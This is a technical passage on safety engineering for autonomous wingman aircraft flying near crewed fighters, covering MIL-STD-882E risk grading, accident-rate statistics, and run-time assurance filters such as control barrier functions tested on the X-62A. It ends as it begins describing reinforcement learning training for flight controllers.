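The accounts differ on who was at fault. The Air Force censored the official finding in the documents it gave the Post, but some of the documents suggest that investigators at least partly blamed the air traffic controller, a civilian contractor who temporarily lost rank and had to retrain. Two Pentagon officials told the Post that the drone operator was not at fault. sUAS News' *Hercules did run down RQ-7B in Afghanistan* (2013) printed what it presented as the official finding, without naming its source. That text attributes the collision to a procedural deviation by the Hercules and to the management of the airspace. An Army colonel quoted in UAS Vision's *Ground-Based Sense-and-Avoid Would Have Prevented Hercules/Shadow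 Mid-Air Collision* said the Shadow was where it was supposed to be, in a holding pattern that air traffic control had assigned.

In every version, people were responsible for keeping the two aircraft apart. Most military drones of the time carried no radar or anti-collision system, the Post reports, so one person's mistake could go uncorrected until the impact. The delay in the formula therefore had no upper limit. Another Army official told UAS Vision that "even with procedural controls there is a need for active deconfliction", meaning something that watches the traffic and moves aircraft apart. Giving CCAs a separate block of altitude to protect their crewed lead has the same weakness, since it works only while every aircraft is in the right block.

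### Grading the risk under MIL-STD-882

The US Department of Defense's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, ranks safeguards by how well they work. Engineers should first try to eliminate the hazard through design, then change the design to reduce the risk, then add safety devices, then warnings. Procedures and training come last, and programmes should avoid relying on them alone when an accident could kill someone.

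Analysts rate the severity and probability of each hazard to decide which ones need the most work. An accident is catastrophic if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability or at least $10 million in losses. It is critical if it could cause a permanent partial disability, put three people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. Accidents with lesser injuries and losses are marginal or negligible. The probabilities in the table are examples from the standard, and programmes may replace them.

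| Probability level | Example value | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Below 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

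A collision between a wingman and its crewed lead is classed as catastrophic, so the risk can never be graded below Medium unless the programme eliminates the hazard. Losing a wingman that costs more than $10 million is also classed as catastrophic, even if nobody is hurt. Because the grade combines harm to people with financial loss, a programme that wants to know the risk to the lead's crew has to track it separately.

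The table also leaves out the unit. One in a million could mean per flight hour, per missile firing or per aircraft lifetime, and the choice can change the grade. If a wingman would hit its lead once in two million flight hours, the collision is classed as improbable per hour, and the risk is Medium. If each wingman flies 4,000 hours in its life, the chance per lifetime is 1 in 500, which is classed as occasional, and the risk is High. A fleet of 500 such aircraft would fly two million hours in total and would have one collision on average. The standard requires programmes to record their numerical definitions, which readers need to interpret a risk grade.

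One collision per million flight hours is a plausible target for a wingman. The Air Force's crewed aircraft had about 11.8 severe accidents of all kinds per million flight hours in fiscal 2023, so a wingman that met the target would add 8 or 9% to its lead's existing risk. Four such wingmen would add about a third, so an air force might have to set the target for each at one collision per four million flight hours.

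### Grading software by how much it controls

MIL-STD-882E does not rely on this matrix alone for software, on the grounds that nobody can derive a software function's failure probability from historical data. Engineers instead grade each software function by how much control it has, and the grade determines how much analysis and testing they must do.

| Software control category | What the software does | Criticality index if an accident could kill |
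|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, and nothing else can detect a fault and step in safely | 1 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware but leaves independent safeguards time to step in, or shows information an operator must act on at once | 1 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, with independent backups | 2 |
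| 4. Influential | Supplies safety information, but no operator action is needed to avoid an accident | 3 |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over anything dangerous and supplies no safety information | 5 |

Index 1 requires analysis of the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing. Index 2 requires the same work except the code analysis, and index 3 also omits the design analysis. If a programme skips work that index 1 requires, it must record the software's contribution to risk as High. The programme manager then decides whether to pay for the work or ask a more senior authority to accept the risk.

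The separation calculation helps decide the software's category. If a wingman is 158 feet from its lead and closing at 100 feet per second, a safeguard that takes half a second has just enough room to stop it. One that takes two seconds is too late, and if it is the only safeguard, the software is in effect autonomous. Labeling the software category 2 instead of category 1 reduces the work for a critical accident, but not for a collision that could kill, because both categories then lead to index 1.

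Analysts must also assign a probability to software errors when they include software in a fault tree. A briefing published by NDIA, a US defence industry association, cites the Pentagon's software safety handbook, which requires analysts to set this probability to 1 unless they have analysis to justify less. For a neural network with a safety filter, this means assuming that the network will give a dangerous command, so the calculated chance of a collision depends almost entirely on the filter. This is pessimistic about the network, but it sensibly avoids claiming credit for behaviour that nobody can yet predict.

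### Whether the standard fits autonomy

MIL-STD-882E dates from 2012. The Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) is the amended text, known as Change 1. It appears to still be in force, since the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a safety supplement issued in May, cites 882E. The amendment did little to address autonomy. It brought harm to civilians in military operations into system safety reviews, according to DeLuca and Vega's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (2024).

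The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) supplements MIL-STD-882E because autonomous capabilities bring safety challenges "beyond those addressed in other safety guidance". Its examples include systems that keep learning, unpredictable behaviour in tightly coupled systems, and a machine that causes unintended harm to complete its mission. The guide gives general precepts and leaves each programme to turn them into requirements.

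The software categories measure how much the software controls but not how predictable it is, so a simple autopilot and a neural network with the same authority get the same index. Analysing the code is useful for the autopilot but reveals little about the neural network. An engineer could therefore complete every task for index 1 and still not know what the network would do in an unfamiliar formation.

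The standard sensibly calls for engineers to reassess an existing software function's control category when the function becomes part of a larger group of systems. This happens when one company's mission autonomy is installed in another company's airframe and that aircraft teams with a fighter.

*Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) makes the narrower complaint that the standard does little to define specific ways to reduce each level of risk. A revision could address some of this. DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024), a Pentagon briefing, reports that a working group had identified 62 gaps in the standard and that two further editions, 882F and 882G, would follow if approved. The briefing doesn't list the gaps, so it is unclear how many concern autonomy.

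### Why flight hours cannot prove a low rate

The obvious way to show that a wingman meets a target accident rate is to fly it and count the accidents. If accidents happen independently at a constant rate *r* per hour, the chance of flying *n* hours without one is *e*^(−*rn*), where *e* is about 2.718. That chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. After *n* hours without an accident, an engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*.

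Showing that the accident rate is below one per million flight hours takes three million hours without an accident. Twenty aircraft each flying 20 hours a month would fly 4,800 hours a year and need 625 years. A single accident would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours, or nearly a thousand years. A wingman with a true rate of one accident per million hours would have only a 5% chance of flying three million hours without one, so it would need a rate far below the target to be likely to pass.

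A year without an accident would show only that that fleet's accident rate is below one in 1,600 hours, or 62.5 per 100,000. The Air Force's rate for crewed aircraft in fiscal 2023 was about 1.2 per 100,000. Showing with 95% confidence that the fleet matches that rate would take about 254,000 accident-free hours, or 53 years. A fleet of 1,000 CCAs, with each aircraft flying as often, would take 13 months, but by then the aircraft would already be in service alongside people. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that traditional verification of an autonomous control system may need hundreds of billions of hours, which would imply a far stricter target.

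These calculations are also optimistic, because they treat every flight hour as equally informative. Engineers learn little about joining formation from an hour of straight transit. The American military's drones had logged more than four million flight hours by 2014, and officials told the Post of only two mid-air collisions, the one at Sharana and another in Iraq between a helicopter and a small hand-launched drone. That is about one collision per two million hours, a rate that would count as improbable. But those drones mostly flew alone, whereas a wingman has to approach its lead on nearly every flight, so counting collisions per join-up would be less misleading. After an update to the mission autonomy, the hours flown on the old version are also weaker evidence about the new one.

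Counting smaller failures, such as breaches of the separation minimum, makes the target easier to test. If one breach in a thousand leads to a collision, a rate below one breach per 1,000 hours is enough to meet the one-in-a-million target, and 3,000 hours without a breach would demonstrate that rate. The 20 aircraft could fly those hours in under eight months. However, somebody has to justify the one-in-a-thousand figure with analysis, simulation or tests of the safeguards. The figure will be wrong if the faults that cause a breach also disable the safeguards meant to prevent a collision.

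### Accident rates with and without a crew

The US military counts an accident as Class A, its most serious category, if it causes a death or permanent total disability, destroys an aircraft or costs at least $2.5 million, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents*. The cost threshold was $2 million when the Post wrote. Air Force Times (2024) reported that in fiscal 2023 the Air Force had 1.18 such accidents per 100,000 flight hours with crewed aircraft and 2.91 with uncrewed ones, about two and a half times the crewed rate. Older figures for individual aircraft types complicate this comparison.

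| Aircraft | Period | Class A accidents per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| F-16 fighter | 1975 to 1982 | 15.5 |
| MQ-1 Predator drone | First dozen years | 13.7 |
| MQ-1 Predator drone | 2009 to about 2014 | 4.79 |
| MQ-9 Reaper drone | Five years to about 2014 | 3.17 |
| F-16 fighter | Five years to about 2014 | 1.96 |
| F-15 fighter | Five years to about 2014 | 1.47 |
| MQ-9 Reaper drone | Fiscal 2017 | 1.4 |

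The early F-16 figure is the sum of yearly counts in *F-16 Flight Mishap History*, an Air Force record. The F-16, a crewed fighter, did slightly worse over its first 200,000 hours than the Predator did in its first dozen years. The Predator, Reaper and Global Hawk all started badly too, and Air Force Times (2018) attributes their improvement to practice and growing flight hours. The Reaper's figure for 2017 is based on four accidents in 292,000 hours. The age of a type therefore explains a good part of the difference between crewed and uncrewed aircraft. Very early rates are also nearly meaningless. The F-16 had one accident in its first 161 hours, a rate of 621 per 100,000 hours, so the crash of one YFQ-42A in April 2026 is weak evidence of how safe the type will be.

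The Predator crashed often partly because of its design. It had one engine, one alternator and no backup for either. Frank Pace of General Atomics, which built it, told the Post that people expected the enemy to shoot Predators down and so didn't want to spend money on redundant systems. Of the 269 that the Air Force bought, 40 percent crashed in Class A accidents. CCAs are also supposed to be cheap enough to lose. If a CCA programme saves money by leaving out backup systems, its aircraft could crash at a similar rate while flying next to crewed fighters.

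The comparison is weakest on the questions that matter most for teaming. People flew these drones remotely, so the figures contain almost no information about mission autonomy. Pace blamed most Predator accidents on pilots' mistakes during landing, which automatic landing might prevent. Drones like the Reaper also spend long hours circling, while a CCA will fly more like a fighter. A Class A rate does not distinguish a drone that falls into a lake from one that kills a crew. The Post found no deaths from military drone accidents up to 2014, despite more than 400 major crashes.

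The records are incomplete as well. Army safety officials reported in 2013 that, over nine months, the Army's drones had crashed at ten times the rate of its crewed aircraft. They warned that the true rate was higher because commanders were not reporting every accident. The Air Force's public accident data for the MQ-9 ended with fiscal 2021, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Fell Off*.

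A requirement to be "as safe as a crewed aircraft" also changes whenever the accident rate of crewed aircraft does. AVweb's *Sharp Rise In Serious Military Accidents Last Year* reports that the rate of serious accidents across the US military rose 55% between fiscal 2020 and 2024. *Severe non-combat military aviation 'mishaps' up from 2025, data shows* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) found that by late July 2026, severe non-combat accidents had already passed the total for 2025. In the Air Force's *DAF Mishap Summary* (2026), the rate of destroyed aircraft rises from 0.42 per 100,000 hours in 2025 to 1.16 in 2026 (up to 21 May). A wingman judged against the 2026 rate could crash nearly three times as often as one judged against the 2025 rate and still pass, so the requirement should be a fixed number.

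## Limiting in flight what the autonomous aircraft can do

Nobody can fly enough hours to prove that a neural network will always keep its aircraft clear of the lead aircraft. Engineers can instead assume that the network will sometimes give a dangerous command, and protect against it with run time assurance. A simpler, independent program between the network and the controls monitors the aircraft in flight and changes or replaces commands that would break a safety limit.

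The safeguard has four parts. An untrusted controller, such as a neural network, flies the mission. A monitor compares the aircraft's position, speed and often its next command with the safety limits. A backup controller can fly one simple manoeuvre, such as rolling level and climbing. Decision logic then chooses which command reaches the aircraft. The standards body ASTM International set out this architecture in its standard F3269, first published in 2017 for uncrewed aircraft and widened in 2021 to aircraft in general. The standard adds a part that checks the data going into the monitor. It describes how to build the safeguard, but each programme sets its own limits, such as the separation minimum.

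With a monitor and a backup manoeuvre, engineers have to show that the monitor reacts in time and that the manoeuvre works from every state in which the aircraft might need it. This is much easier than predicting what the neural network will do. The software for both can be short programs with explicit rules, so the code analysis that MIL-STD-882E calls for is useful here, although it reveals little about a neural network. But the safety of the team then depends on the monitor, the data it receives and the limits that people wrote for it.

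### Switching, latched and filtering designs

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish three designs by how they intervene. If a wingman closes too fast while joining its lead, one of them, the switching design, replaces the command from the network flying the aircraft with a pre-planned breakaway and gives control back once the danger has passed. The network may repeat the approach, so control can pass back and forth several times in a few seconds.

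A latched design holds the breakaway until the wingman meets a set condition, such as being 1,000 feet clear. This prevents repeated switching in and out of the breakaway, but the wingman must then rejoin the formation, which means approaching the lead again.

A filtering design changes the network's command only as much as the limit requires. For example, the wingman may close a little more slowly than the network commanded, while the network stays in control. This is the most attractive of the three designs for close formation, because a violent breakaway can endanger the lead and any other wingmen nearby. It is also the hardest to check, because the filter's correction is different every time and depends on a mathematical model of the aircraft. Engineers can test a fixed breakaway as a single manoeuvre, and the lead's pilot can learn to recognise it.

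Have Leash combines two of these designs, filtering and switching. It has a safety filter, and a separate monitor switches control to the safety pilot when the aircraft exceeds a flight limit, such as one on speed or load.

Engineers can also run the filter during the network's training, so that the training never includes a collision. The network might then depend on the filter, so the Have Leash plan includes flights with one network trained with the filter and another trained without it.

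### The mathematics of a filter

A filter needs an exact definition of "safe". Engineers write it as a function *h* of the aircraft's state. States in which *h* is zero or positive are safe and make up the safe set, and states in which *h* is negative are unsafe.

The safe set must contain only states from which the aircraft can *stay* safe. The obvious choice for collision avoidance, *h* = *D* − *m*, where *D* is the distance between the two aircraft and *m* is the separation minimum, does not ensure this. A wingman can be farther away than the minimum but already closing too fast to stay outside it.

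The separation formula shows how to build such a set. Leaving out position error and delay for the moment, a wingman that closes at speed *v* and can brake at a relative acceleration *a* needs *v*²/(2*a*) feet to stop closing. It can recover if that distance fits into the room it has left:

*v* ≤ √(2*a*(*D* − *m*))

A wingman 400 feet from its lead, with a minimum separation of 100 feet, has 300 feet in which to stop closing. If it can brake at 2 g relative to the lead, which is 64.4 feet per second squared, the highest closing speed from which it can recover is √(2 × 64.4 × 300), or about 197 feet per second. At 200 feet per second it would need 311 feet and would end up 11 feet inside the minimum, however good its software was. At 150 feet from the lead, the highest recoverable closing speed falls to 80 feet per second.

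A better safety function is *h* = *s* − *v*, where *s* is the highest closing speed from which the wingman can recover and *v* is its current closing speed. At 400 feet and 150 feet per second, *h* is 47 feet per second.

The filter also needs a rule for how quickly the wingman may use up that margin. This rule is the barrier condition:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

Here d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which the margin changes and *α* is a positive number that the designers choose. If *α* is 0.5 per second, the margin may shrink at a rate of up to half its current size per second. The condition barely restricts a wingman with a large margin. When the margin is zero, it cannot shrink at all, so the wingman cannot leave the safe set. If there is always a command that satisfies this condition, engineers call *h* a control barrier function.

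In the example, the distance to the lead is shrinking at *v*, which reduces *s*, while braking reduces *v*. Working out d*h*/d*t* gives the least braking that the filter can accept:

braking ≥ *av*/*s* − *α*(*s* − *v*)

The table applies this at 400 feet, with *α* at 0.5 per second.

| Closing speed | Speed to spare | What the filter requires |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ft/s | 147 ft/s | Accelerate towards the lead at no more than 1.77 g |
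| 100 ft/s | 97 ft/s | Accelerate towards the lead at no more than 0.48 g |
| 150 ft/s | 47 ft/s | Brake at 0.80 g or more |
| 180 ft/s | 17 ft/s | Brake at 1.57 g or more |
| 197 ft/s | 0 | Brake at 2 g |

Finally, the filter picks the allowed command nearest to the network's command. If the network outputs a command of 1 g towards the lead while the aircraft is closing at 100 feet per second, the filter reduces it to 0.48 g. If the network outputs the same command at 180 feet per second, the filter commands 1.57 g of braking instead. The filter doesn't change a command that already satisfies the condition.

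A real command has several parts, such as power, roll and pitch, and the aircraft has several limits. The general problem is to choose the command *u* that minimises ‖*u* − *u*desired‖², the squared difference from the network's command, while satisfying the barrier condition for every limit. Because power and roll come in different units, designers have to give each part a weight, and these weights help determine whether a wingman stays within its limits by slowing, climbing or turning.

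In this example the filter never commands more than the 2 g available, because the definition of *s* accounts for the available braking. This is much harder to achieve for a whole aircraft, which has to roll before it can turn and can roll only so fast.

### The Guardrails flights

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* that they flew a system of this kind on the X-62A VISTA, the modified F-16 also considered in Have Leash. To their knowledge, nobody had used control barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft before.

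Their system, Guardrails, avoids the optimisation by blending two commands. Its software repeatedly simulates what would happen if the aircraft began its backup manoeuvre at that moment. The smallest safety margin along the simulated path becomes *h*, provided that the manoeuvre also ends in a state where the aircraft can remain safe. The aircraft then receives

(1 − *λ*) × the pilot's command + *λ* × the backup command, where *λ* = *e*^(−*βh*)

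and *β* is a positive number that sets how close to a limit the blending begins. Far from every limit, *λ* is almost zero and the pilot flies normally. At the edge of the safe set, *λ* is 1 and the backup manoeuvre has full control.

The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn. It takes the aircraft away from a boundary without changing altitude, which keeps it within both its horizontal and altitude limits. The designers limited load separately by capping the commanded g.

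The Air Force's Test Pilot School flew the system five times at Edwards Air Force Base between 9 and 20 September 2024. Guardrails completed all 14 test points. A human pilot gave the commands throughout and tried to exceed the g-force and altitude limits and cross the area boundaries. No learned controller flew the aircraft, and no test point set a minimum distance from another aircraft.

In the load test, the pilot pulled hard on the stick to demand far more than the 4 g limit. In the altitude test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling at 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor at 18,700 feet. The aircraft stayed between them, and the pilot always kept some control. In a boundary test, the pilot flew straight at the edge of the permitted area, and Guardrails banked the aircraft until it was flying parallel to the edge. The pilot then tried for about 25 seconds to roll across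 it and failed. The hardest tests combined all three types of limit, including a ten-minute test in which the pilot repeatedly tried to exceed them.

The system held the altitude and boundary limits every time, but the measured load exceeded its limit by fractions of a g, so the claim that it held all the limits needs qualification. The command stayed within the limit, but the aircraft's response overshot because its controls behave in a more complicated way than the model assumed. Singletary and colleagues suggest a larger margin or a better model. An overshoot of this kind is harmless at 4 g in an F-16, but an equivalent overshoot in distance might be dangerous next to another aircraft.

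The flights also showed two side effects. When the pilot pushed against the altitude floor, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the backup manoeuvre. Giving the pilot less control near the limit would reduce the bobbing, but the team considered it more important for the pilot to keep some control. Guardrails also began to act relatively far from the floor.

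Deliberate attempts to break the limits are a tougher test than ordinary flying, and a real jet provides far better evidence than a simulation. But if the 14 tests had been independent random trials, 14 successes in a row would show with 95% confidence only that the system fails less than about 19% of the time. The mathematical guarantee applies to nearly any source of commands, including a neural network, but it treats the aircraft as a single point flying through still air. The team was also reporting on its own system, and Singletary runs 3Laws, a company turning this research into products.

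The backup turn would need to change before a wingman could use it near a lead. Guardrails chose the shorter turn, left or right, and in formation that turn could pass straight through the lead's position. Singletary and colleagues list avoidance of other aircraft as future work. They propose adding the distance between the aircraft to the safety function and designing an evasive backup manoeuvre.

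### Collision avoidance in simulation, and a later flight

Some of the same researchers had already simulated the missing case. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024) put a safety filter on a simulated aircraft and sent another across its path. In the simpler simulations, the intruder started 10,000 feet away and closed at 400 feet per second, and the filter had to keep the two aircraft at least 98 feet (30 metres) apart.

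The first version of the filter avoided the intruder by accelerating and climbing, but then failed at a boundary. Its mathematics was correct, but the designers had included the aircraft's speed and direction in the safety function and left out its bank angle, so the filter could not make the aircraft roll into a turn. Instead, it commanded the aircraft to slow down and stop in front of the boundary. This would be reasonable for a quadcopter, and an earlier version of Guardrails did stop one from over 100 kilometres per hour, but a jet would fall if it stopped in mid-air.

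A second version of the filter included the turn rate, and with it the aircraft avoided both the intruder and the boundaries. Molnar and colleagues then tested the filter on a much more detailed model of the X-62A, built from flight data, with a neural network as the untrusted controller. The filter changed the network's commands, and the simulated jet avoided the other aircraft.

This study tested something closer to teaming than the Guardrails flights did, but it is much weaker evidence because it covers only one encounter in a simulator. Its formal guarantee also assumes that the aircraft can carry out any command, however large. Molnar and colleagues adjusted the settings by hand until the commands looked reasonable, and they acknowledge that simply capping the commands would lose the guarantee. They proposed the backup-manoeuvre method as a remedy, and Guardrails later used a version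 of it in flight.

Lockheed Martin (2026) announced in August that, in a later test series, an AI agent used data from an infrared sensor pod to fly the X-62A into an intercept position on a live T-38 trainer. The stated aim was to replace simulated targets with real sensor data. A successful intercept shows that the agent could find and approach another aircraft, but it gives little evidence of whether a filter would have stopped the agent from coming too close.

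### The systems that already protect pilots

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a form of run time assurance with the pilot as the untrusted controller, has been saving fighter pilots for over a decade. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain, and if it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that a pilot from an allied country lost consciousness in an F-16 during a training manoeuvre, and the system rolled the jet upright and recovered it.

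Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® AI and Autonomy* credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. It attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground, and claims that the system can prevent 98% of those accidents. The 98% is the developer's own estimate, but the individual saves are hard to dispute because an unconscious pilot can't pull up.

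The F-35 received the system in 2019. The US Navy plans to fit it to two of its carrier jets, the Super Hornet and the Growler, Aviation Week reports. Israel will soon fit it to F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

This record is the best evidence that a simple monitor with a simple manoeuvre can work in a fighter, but it applies only partly to teaming. Engineers can load a map of the ground before take-off, and pulling up is nearly always the right way to avoid it. Another aircraft moves, so it has to report its position or be found by sensors, and it may dodge in the same direction.

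Progress on the air-to-air counterpart, Auto ACAS, has been slower. In a 2015 test called Have Raider, conventional software flew a wingman into formation. Auto ACAS was on board but only recorded when it would have intervened, and the safety pilot was the main protection against a collision, according to Hobbs and colleagues. Air Combat Command has described plans to merge the air and ground systems into one, Auto ICAS, and to modify the fighter fleet over five years. AFRL described the combined system as close to entering service when Auto GCAS had saved 11 pilots; Lockheed Martin now counts 13. These statements of intent shouldn't give a fighter pilot much confidence that an automatic system will step in when a wingman gets too close.

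Airliners carry a system, TCAS, that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid other aircraft. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reports a modelling estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about eight when only one of the two aircraft carries it. A safeguard that effective would not make a poor controller safe enough. If a network would hit the lead once in 100,000 flight hours without the safeguard, it would still do so once in 800,000 hours with it, which misses a target of one in a million.

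TCAS is also too slow for formation flying. Its calculations allow pilots five seconds to respond, and a wingman closing at 100 feet per second would cover 500 feet in that time.

### When the position is wrong or the lead turns suddenly

A wrong position report from the lead causes errors in the filter as well as the network, because it shifts the whole safe set. A larger margin helps with small, known errors, but it can't cover a report that may be wrong by any amount.

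Designers of airliner systems have worked for decades on how to handle uncertain position data. Aircraft broadcast their satellite positions, but a collision avoidance system must check a broadcast by sending a radio query to the other aircraft's transponder before relying on it. The reply time gives an independent measurement of range. TCAS uses a single best estimate of the other aircraft's position and withholds its advice if the track is very uncertain. Its successor, ACAS X, uses a set of possible positions and the probability of each, which Katz and colleagues report improves performance.

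A wingman could do the same, using its own radar or camera as the second source. Withholding action is a worse option for a wingman than for an airliner, which still has pilots and air traffic controllers to keep it safe. A wingman that loses track of its lead would do better to move away from it, if it knows which direction is away. Transponder queries give away an aircraft's position, so a wingman may not be able to use them near an enemy.

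The limit of 197 feet per second assumed perfect data, an instant response and a full 2 g of relative braking. With 30 feet of position error and half a second of delay, the highest recoverable closing speed at 400 feet drops to about 157 feet per second. If the lead may also turn towards the wingman at 1 g, that speed drops further, to about 117 feet per second.

In Have Leash the lead keeps to its planned manoeuvre, and in the simpler simulations by Molnar and colleagues the intruder flew in a straight line. In combat, the filter would need extra distance to allow for a hard turn, though communication might reduce how much. Airliner systems can exchange the direction of their avoidance manoeuvres, so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends, and a fighter could similarly send its wingmen the pilot's control inputs as the turn begins. This would shorten the wingman's delay in reacting,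 but it depends on the data link, so the wingman would need to fall back on a wider spacing when the messages stop.

A filter's correction can also surprise the lead's pilot. Molnar and colleagues ran the same encounter with two different filters. The aircraft accelerated, climbed and turned left with one, and slowed down and turned without climbing with the other. Both filters avoided the collision, but a pilot flying beside the aircraft would have needed to know which one it carried to predict its maneuver. This is an argument for always correcting in the same direction, such as back and down, even though that is slightly less efficient and departs from choosing the nearest allowed command.

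### Monitors that conflict or act too often

Adding monitors doesn't always add safety, because their limits can conflict. If the lead is close on a wingman's left and the edge of the permitted airspace is close on its right, the collision limit requires a right turn while the boundary limit requires a left turn. If no command satisfies both, the optimisation has no solution. Designers can let the software relax one limit, but that limit is then no longer guaranteed, and somebody has to decide beforehand which one matters less. Crossing a boundary is usually better than hitting the lead, but perhaps not if an airliner is on the other side.

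In Have Leash, the filter, the switching monitor and the safety pilot all operate at once. The switching monitor turns off the filter along with the network, so a hard swerve to avoid the lead could exceed the load limit, trip the monitor and be cut off halfway through. To prevent this, Hobbs and colleagues nest the limits so that the filter never commands anything that would trip the monitor or alarm the pilot into taking over. This works, but it leaves the filter with less braking than the aircraft could physically deliver. It also relies on someone being there to take control. In an uncrewed wingman, the monitor would have to hand over to another program, which would need its own protection against collisions.

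Another approach is to merge all the limits into one. Guardrails uses the smallest of the individual margins and one backup manoeuvre that satisfies every limit. Molnar and colleagues use a smooth approximation to the smallest margin, which is easier to compute with. Neither method resolves conflicts between limits, and Molnar and colleagues say it is still an open problem to determine when a general combination works.

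The smooth version always underestimates the margin, by as much as ln(*N*)/*κ* for *N* limits, where *κ* is a setting that the designers choose. With three limits and the setting used in the simpler simulations, the underestimate can reach 157 metres, or about 515 feet. That would matter little to an aircraft with miles of room, but in formation the filter could push a wingman away from a good position 500 feet from its lead. Designers can increase *κ* to shrink the error, but the filter's response then changes more abruptly as one limit takes over from another.

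Blending has a similar problem. If engineers measured the margin in feet and set *β* to 0.01, a wingman flying 50 feet outside its minimum would get 61% of its command from the backup manoeuvre and the rest from the network, so it could not hold formation. With *β* at 0.1, the backup's share at 50 feet is under 1%, but it has to rise to 100% over those 50 feet, which takes half a second if the wingman is closing at 100 feet per second.

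Katz and colleagues note that needless interventions distract pilots and make them trust a system less, and that TCAS has produced many needless alerts as the airspace has become busier. Its logic is a large collection of if-then rules, and changing one can affect the alert rate and the collision risk in ways that are hard to predict. In a formation of five aircraft, a wingman that swerves unnecessarily could also come close enough to another wingman to trigger the other's filter.

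Auto GCAS avoids unnecessary activations by waiting until the last moment. One of Air Combat Command's requirements is that the system "should only activate when required to prevent ground collisions". A late, hard recovery makes sense for a pilot about to hit a mountain, but it leaves little room for bad data and may cause another emergency if an aircraft is flying alongside. The designers of ACAS X instead specify how bad a collision is compared with a false alert, and a computer works out the policy that balances them. An air force would have to make the same comparison for autonomous wingmen, and the right balance would probably differ between 5,000 feet of separation and 200 feet.

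### Hazards that no distance limit captures

A wingman can keep its distance and still block the lead's escape route, as the Have Leash analysis found. It can also fly through the lead's jet wash. Hobbs and colleagues' rule for avoiding it is to stay at least 50 feet from the path the lead has flown over the past 60 seconds, which at 400 knots is nearly seven nautical miles long. They admit that this oversimplifies how jet wash behaves. They also point out that the danger depends on how long the aircraft stays in the wash. Crossing it quickly may do no harm, but lingering can wear out the aircraft or make it lose control. Losing sight of the other aircraft for a few seconds is also acceptable in some circumstances.

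A hard limit suits such hazards poorly because it would treat a brief crossing as an emergency. Have Leash uses soft rules for them, and the safety pilot judges when a breach has gone on too long. An uncrewed wingman has no safety pilot, but a timer might replace part of that judgement, for example by allowing two seconds in the jet wash before the filter acts. Engineers would have to find the right time limit for each aircraft and position.

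In another example, engineers found during the Guardrails flights that the X-62A sometimes lost speed rapidly while the system was enforcing other limits. The model behind Guardrails left out changes in airspeed because the system didn't control them, so the calculated margin didn't account for the loss. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack. That is a sensible fix, although each added limit can conflict with the others.

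Faults may also lie below the filter, in the autopilot. According to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, the April crash was caused by a glitch in a new high-performance autopilot that General Atomics had developed for the CCA prototype. A filter on the mission autonomy can send the autopilot a safe command, but it can't make a faulty autopilot carry it out. The X-62A can respond to such a fault because its switching monitor can turn off the experimental software and return the aircraft to the flight controls of an ordinary F-16, with a pilot to fly it. A new type of uncrewed aircraft has no older flight controls to return to, so its designers would have to build a second, simpler autopilot and keep it free of the first one's faults.

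## Testing learned flight software, from simulation to live formation

A run-time filter can block a learned controller's most dangerous commands, but it can't turn a poor controller into a good wingman. Frequent corrections surprise the lead aircraft's pilot, and some hazards have no distance limit for the filter to enforce. Engineers still have to find out how the controller flies, starting in the simulator where they train it.

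### How training produces a controller

In reinforcement learning, a neural network flies a simulated aircraft and receives a score for the results. Several times a second, it takes in the aircraft's state, such as its position and speed relative to the lead, and outputs a command. The simulator calculates what happens next and adds or subtracts points, called the reward. Training tries to maximise the average total,

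*J* = E[*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …]

where *r*₀, *r*₁ and so on are the rewards at each step, E means the average over many simulated flights, and *γ* is a number slightly below 1 that makes early rewards count for more than late ones. The network's first commands are close to random. After each batch of flights, the training algorithm adjusts the network so that commands that led to better totals than expected become more likely. Engineers never specify the right command. They specify only the score.

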